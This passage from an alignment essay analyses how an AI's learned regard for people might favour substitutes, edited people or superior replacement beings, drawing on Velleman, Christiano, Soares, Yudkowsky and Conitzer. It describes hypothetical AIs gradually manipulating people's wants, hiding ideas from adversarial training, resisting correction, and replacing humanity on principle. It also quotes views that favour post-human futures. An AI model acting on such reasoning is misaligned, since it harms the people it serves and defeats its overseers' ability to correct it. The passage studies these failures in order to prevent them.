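The worked example earlier in the report added realness to warmth, so enough warmth could always make up for not being a person. Suppose the AI multiplies them instead:

regard = realness × warmth

| Companion | Realness | Warmth | Regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Purpose-built artefact | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Simulation that the AI counts as one-fifth real | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
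| Living person edited to be warmer | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rude person | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

An artefact now scores nothing, however warm it is, and the trainers have no realness weight to get right. But the answer is incomplete, because the AI would still prefer an edited person to a typical one, such as the same woman after it had made her more cheerful, more grateful and more in need of its help.

Multiplication also makes the AI very sensitive to doubtful cases. At a warmth of 5, a simulation beats a typical person as soon as the AI counts it as more than 16 per cent real, and at a warmth of 50 the threshold falls to 1.6 per cent. A rude person also scores lower than a doll, because their warmth is negative and being real gives it more weight.

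Attachment to particular people fits the same formula if realness means being one of those people. A newly made being then also scores 0. The edited woman still scores 5, as long as the AI regards her as the person it has always known. The AI may not see editing her as disloyal, just as people who love an old house may still put in new windows.

### Valuing people as they already are

Velleman's account of love would remove the reason for editing. He starts from Immanuel Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but a person has dignity, which allows no equivalent.

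Velleman explains the difference by the kind of goal involved. Most goals are results that someone could bring about. Nobody can bring about every good result, so people have to compare them, which gives each one a value relative to the others. But a person already exists, so respecting or loving someone means appreciating them as they are, and does not in itself involve wanting to produce anything. Velleman thinks respect keeps us from using people as mere tools, and love goes further by lowering our emotional defences against them.

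He also explains how everybody can be irreplaceable for the same reason. We can judge that all people have equal value because they can all care about things and act for reasons. But the right response to that value is to refuse to replace one person with another.

An AI with this attitude would not rank people at all, so real people would not rank highest. It would gain nothing by editing the woman, because there would be no score to raise. Newly made minds would deserve the same respect once they existed, but their value would be no reason to make them. Kieran Setiya, a philosopher with a similar view, thinks that being human is what makes someone lovable, which might exclude artificial minds.

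The difficulty is that AI training consists largely of ranking. When people pick the better of two answers, the model learns to compare. Trainers could reward it for declining to compare a person with a proposed replacement, but an AI that ran a hospital would still have to decide who got the last bed. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century moral philosopher, found Kant's idea perplexing because a goal is normally something to be achieved, and the designers of a system that achieves goals would have the same trouble. Velleman's kind of respect, like the action-focused motives discussed earlier, mostly rules out actions, so it might keep the AI from harming people without giving it much reason to help them.

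### What people themselves want

Hardly anyone wants an AI to replace or redesign them, so an AI that cared about people getting what they want would seem to have a strong reason to leave them alone. Many living people also want children and hope that humanity will continue, so this AI could take an interest in future generations that an AI attached only to living people would lack.

But caring about wants is not quite the same as caring about the people who have them. Velleman imagines someone who attends religious services because their late mother would have wished it. They might do it to fulfil her wishes or for her sake, and only the second motive is directed at her. A stranger who gave her his seat on the bus could have wanted to fulfil her wishes without feeling anything for her.

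An AI that valued fulfilled wishes in general could make new beings with very simple wishes and fulfil trillions of those wishes. It could also change what existing people wish for. Suppose a man wants ten things, one of which is not to be manipulated, and the AI can provide that and seven others. His score is 8 out of 10. The AI could instead talk him out of the two wants it can't satisfy and his objection to manipulation. He would then want seven things and have them all, so his score would be 7 out of 7.

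The obvious fix is to judge the result by what he wanted beforehand. By that standard, manipulation lowers his score to 7 out of 10, so the AI doesn't manipulate him. But people's wants also change for good reasons. An AI would serve a woman of forty badly if it judged her by what she wanted at fifteen, and one that did this to a whole civilisation would hold it to its present values for ever. The AI needs a way to distinguish good changes from manipulation. If its own tastes affect where it draws that line, it can steer people a little at a time, with each step looking like a change they chose.

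Training could help prevent the cruder kinds of manipulation. Developers could ask people what they want before a conversation and have them judge the results weeks later, instead of rewarding whatever pleases them at the time. This would probably have made chatbots less likely to flatter deluded users. It would work less well against slow influence that also changes people's later judgement.

### Would kindness override the people it helps?

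Christiano and Soares disagreed in 2023 about whether even a little concern for what people want would be enough. Soares had argued that the wish for other kinds of minds to flourish in their own way is itself a human value, and that an AI will not acquire it automatically. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reprints his parable in which an AI burns every human for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows that nobody watches. In the shows, "vaguely human-shaped mockeries" perform dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training.

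Christiano objected to the idea that an AI would care so little about people that it would simply use their atoms, though he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He said that humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them. For example, they care a little about actual cows getting what those cows want. If they cared only about how cows look, "highly optimized cow-shaped objects" could satisfy them better.

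He thought the same would hold if humans met a weak alien species that could talk. Most people would ask the aliens whether they liked the proposed help, learn that they didn't want to die, and try something else. Respect for the aliens' independence would be enough for this, without a theory of what they would want after perfect reflection, and it would take only a trillionth of the universe's resources.

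Soares did not think human kindness was so pure. He said he might spend five dollars to give all fish what they want, but not if the same five dollars could satisfy them in a way that eventually led them to learn the meaning of friendship, because his concern for fish is mixed up with everything else he values. He also thought it easy to ruin creatures by granting their wishes, especially if they gain power before wisdom. Many teenagers, for example, have foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they could.

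Another participant asked why anyone worried about ruining the aliens couldn't leave them alone. This is a good reply to the danger of clumsy help, but it doesn't deal with Soares's fish, because someone who wants to improve the fish doesn't see leaving them alone as the safe choice.

They also disagreed about what human kindness shows. Yudkowsky has listed many accidents of human history that may have produced it, such as the need to trade favours and using empathy to predict other people. Christiano answered that such a list only weakens the inference from humans to AIs. Kindness appeared in the one kind of advanced mind we know, and he saw no good argument that it must be very rare elsewhere. One case is little evidence, but it makes extreme confidence hard to justify in either direction.

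Christiano's cow example answers the argument about substitutes more strongly than his own purpose required. If an AI cares even weakly about what actual people want, a person-shaped object does not satisfy that concern. But a stronger preference for cheerful people could still outweigh it. A reader who loathed factory farming gave another reason for doubt. He liked chickens and wished them well, but he would not be bothered by a future without them.

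### Pointing at what people mean

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody would need to list and weight every human value. An AI's goal could instead refer to humanity and to whatever "those creatures are trying to do", or would be trying to do if they were wiser and knew more. They call this doing what we mean, and think people could one day build an AI that does it.

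This would make real people the maximum without requiring a list of their features, because a mannequin isn't trying to do anything and people aren't trying to become more convenient for an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think the approach removes only one difficulty, the number of human desires. The AI must still have the right idea of which creatures count as humanity and what they are trying to do, and it must care about this in the right way. An AI with a slightly wrong notion of humanity could faithfully serve simulated people, and one that gave too much weight to what we would want if we were wiser could overrule almost anybody.

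They doubt that present methods can give an AI such a goal, because developers train models by rewarding outward behaviour and nobody can check whether the resulting goal is the intended one. They also think it matters more that an AI lets people correct it when they find a mistake, even if the correction greatly changes what it will do. They expect this willingness to be hard to preserve as an AI becomes more capable, since it deliberately impairs the AI's ability to pursue its goal. Their case is strongest for a hurried first attempt, and weaker if developers can work for years with AIs too limited to resist correction.

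### The anteater farm

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer doubts that human wants could guide a superintelligence even if it sincerely tried to follow them. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and tells the story through those humans' memoirs.

In one memoir, humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them beside ant hills to kill them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it, which saddens them, but on average the arrangement maximises their satisfaction. The ants could never have forbidden anteater farms, because they can't understand what a farm is. The humans' learned regard for ants is most satisfied by a strange arrangement that still includes real ants but replaces their natural life.

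Restricting the humans to actions that ants can recognise doesn't help much. The humans may then lead an infected ant away from the colony but not develop an antifungal drug, and the colonies collapse. In another memoir, the ant hill is sacred and nobody may alter it. This prevents editing, but it also means no ant ever lives on another planet, even if ants would have liked to and needed only slightly different hills.

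In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences comes closest to doing what the ants mean. It studies what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and concludes that some would like to travel near the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand relativity would be a very different creature. If the Council gave up and maximised ant pleasure instead, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

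The analogy is weaker if AIs end up only moderately smarter than people. Humans can learn, and they could ask an AI to explain its plans. Conitzer considers this possibility but sees no reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important. His story is therefore most useful as a warning about options that nobody can describe in advance. People's wants are clear enough when they understand the option, such as having a machine take their place.

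### Regard that levels off

An AI might also stop wanting more warmth or more companions once it had enough. The total needs a limit because, as the earlier table showed, limiting only each companion's warmth doesn't work when artefacts take few resources to make.

Suppose this total can't exceed eight billion points, and the people alive today already supply all of them. Adding a quintillion delighted mannequins wouldn't raise it. But mannequins could also supply all eight billion points on their own, so real people would only tie for the maximum, and the AI would have no preference between them and the mannequins.

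Almost anything else the AI wants will then break the tie. Suppose that keeping people takes 100 units of resources while mannequins reach the limit with 1, and that the AI also likes calculating digits of pi, which it values at a billionth of a point per unit of resources. Replacing everybody frees 99 units, worth 99 billionths of a point, and loses it no points, so the AI would replace them. If replacing people lost the AI even one point, doing so would have to free a billion units to make up for it.

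So the limit should apply to warmth and leave the value of real people outside:

total regard = (total warmth, up to a limit) + *k* × (number of real people)

Mannequins can raise the first term to its limit but can't affect the second, so even a fairly small *k* does much to make real people the maximum, until the AI has options in which the resources people use are worth more to it than the people themselves.

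An AI with an open-ended preference will eventually find options it prefers to real people if its abilities keep growing. In Soares's parable, the characters notice that humans have open-ended preferences too. One says that humans would keep turning galaxies into happy civilisations and would never decide they had enough to spare a galaxy for titanium cubes. An AI with open-ended preferences might likewise never spare resources for humanity.

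Even an AI with a limited goal could use unlimited resources to make sure it achieved that goal. The humans who hold the ant hill sacred fill other planets with laboratories to guard one species against disease, meteorites and the ageing of the sun. An AI that wanted only eight billion contented people might do the same to protect them. That would make them safer but leave them little of the universe to use as they liked.

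Developers could encourage levelling off by rewarding a good conversation as much as an ecstatic one, and by penalising excessive warmth such as flattery. This would teach an AI where to stop in a single conversation, but much less about how many friends are enough, because only written scenarios in training resemble a choice between one friend and a trillion.

### Training against substitutes

Developers could penalise an AI for choosing artefacts or imaginary perfect companions over people, as in the tests discussed earlier. The AI might then learn to value people, or it might learn to value only something that the people in the tests had and the substitutes lacked.

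| Substitutes in the training data | What the AI could have learned to value | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Dolls and chatbots | Living human bodies | Newly grown people |
| Newly grown people as well | Human bodies with a long past | Edited people |
| Edited people as well | People who stay as they are | None of these, but the AI might oppose medicine and schooling |

Each row closes a gap and leaves a narrower one, so the training makes progress. The last row shows what happens if the trainers only add prohibitions. The training would also have to include changes that people welcome, such as a cured illness, and reward the AI for allowing them. A cure differs from an unwanted edit in that the person wants it, so at this point the trainers need the AI to care about what people want as well as about the people themselves.

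Peak shift could still make the AI prefer exaggerated versions of people to ordinary ones. Penalising exaggerations in both directions should cancel much of this shift. If a pigeon's trainer withholds food at 540 nanometres as well as at 560, the formula given earlier for colours puts the peak back at 550. This is harder to do for people, because they can differ from the normal in more directions than any trainer could list, while a colour's wavelength can only be too long or too short.

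Adversarial training of image classifiers, which uses a machine to find the classifier's mistakes, suggests a partial solution. Developers could ask the AI, or another one like it, to invent the companions it would like best, and then train it to prefer real people to those. This would find substitutes that no human would think of, but not those that only a later and much more capable AI could invent. An AI that already preferred substitutes might also hide its best ideas.

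### Replacing people on principle

The substitutes discussed so far are ones an AI would favour by mistake, because training gave it the wrong preferences. But an AI could also learn exactly the moral concern its makers wanted and conclude from it that better beings should replace humanity.

Most people think that humans matter more than animals, and they often cite intelligence, self-awareness, and the depth of human love and suffering as reasons. But if such qualities make one being matter more than another, a mind with more of them could matter more than a human. An AI that took this seriously might design beings that were wiser, happier, more creative and never mentally ill. It might then treat people much as dam builders treat the squirrels in a valley they are about to flood, without hating them but also without counting their losses.

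An AI like this would give good answers to nearly every moral question its trainers asked. It would save a child before a dog and a dog before a mosquito. The trainers would notice a problem only when the AI ranked something above the child.

Philosophers usually avoid this conclusion by putting humans at the top of the scale. *Superhuman Moral Standing*, an essay on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, points out that they use the phrase "full moral status", as though no higher status were possible. It asks whether some future beings might have lives more valuable than ours. One way to resist that idea is to set a threshold above which everyone counts equally. But an AI trying to maximize value might then fill the world with beings that barely reached the threshold. It would also need a rule for minds that can merge and split again.

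Some people already hold views close to the AI's. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everybody, since humans need not be the final form of intelligent life. It also says that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist for siding with humanity against digital minds. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* reports that some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources, regard certain futures without ordinary humans as a goal, such as a universe of hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

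A participant in the debate between Christiano and Soares expected that, after enough thought, he would not favour minds that happened to be alive in 2022 over better ones that could have existed. He thought an AI's kindness might likewise be directed at an ideal, exaggerated human. Christiano replied that this was a claim about human nature, and that he did not believe people would lose 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures by thinking for longer.

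Whether substitution on principle is a failure of regard depends on what the developers were trying to teach. If they wanted the AI to be impartial between all possible minds, it has learned that and drawn a conclusion some thoughtful people share. But it has failed if they wanted it to be good to people, since being killed to make room for a superior being is not good for anyone now alive. Developers may not have noticed that these aims differ, because no conversation with a user would make them conflict.

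The AI's reasoning also has a gap, since the belief that new beings would have very valuable lives does not imply that one may kill people to create them. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome minds that surpass humanity, but they compare killing everyone in the way of such a future to what a supervillain would do. They also doubt that the AI's successors would be conscious. Velleman's view gives a more general reason not to replace people. If a person's value is not the kind that allows exchanges, no other being, however valuable, has a claim to that person's place.

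Still, an AI could act on such a principle without killing anybody, by spending its resources on the beings it thought more valuable and letting humanity dwindle. Some people therefore argue that an AI should have a specific commitment to humanity's survival, as a government has to its own citizens, whatever impartial ethics recommends. Such an AI might side with humans even when they were wrong, for example in their treatment of animals or of conscious machines. Other writers want an AI that weighs the interests of every sentient being, because they fear enormous suffering if it does not.

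Conitzer asks what people would do if the argument for replacing humanity turned out to be correct. Suppose morality is objective and requires humanity to die out gradually and leave the universe to a particular kind of lizard. A superintelligence might discover this and act on it. Developers who would still object don't want an impartial AI. Another way to avoid the question is never to let an AI judge humanity from outside. People readily agree that they should go on existing, and as long as they make the decision themselves, they don't have to persuade a machine.

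### Conditions that need each other

An AI attached to particular people would not replace them with mannequins or newly made beings, but it could still edit them. If it cared only about what people want, it would avoid most editing but could make new beings that are easy to please. The two motives protect people much better together. An AI that cared about what these particular people want, and went by wants it had not tampered with, would have no use for new beings and little reason to edit existing people. It would also have a reason to help them have children. This combination is also the best answer to substitution on principle, because it gives existing people a claim that doesn't depend on how they compare with anybody else.

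Neither part helps unless training produces it, and ordinary conversations do not distinguish it from a liking for pleasant company. Telling the two apart requires giving the AI choices between people and substitutes. These choices work best when the trainers also reward the AI for accepting changes that people want, since otherwise it may learn to keep people exactly as they are.

Values that level off protect people only if the AI also prefers real people to substitutes, and the levelling off matters most in the AI's other wants. Suppose the AI values each of the eight billion people now alive at one point, and everything else it could do with their resources at no more than a billion points. Then it will keep them, whatever it learns to build. If any of its other wants has no limit, the people are safe only until the AI finds a use for their resources worth more than eight billion points.
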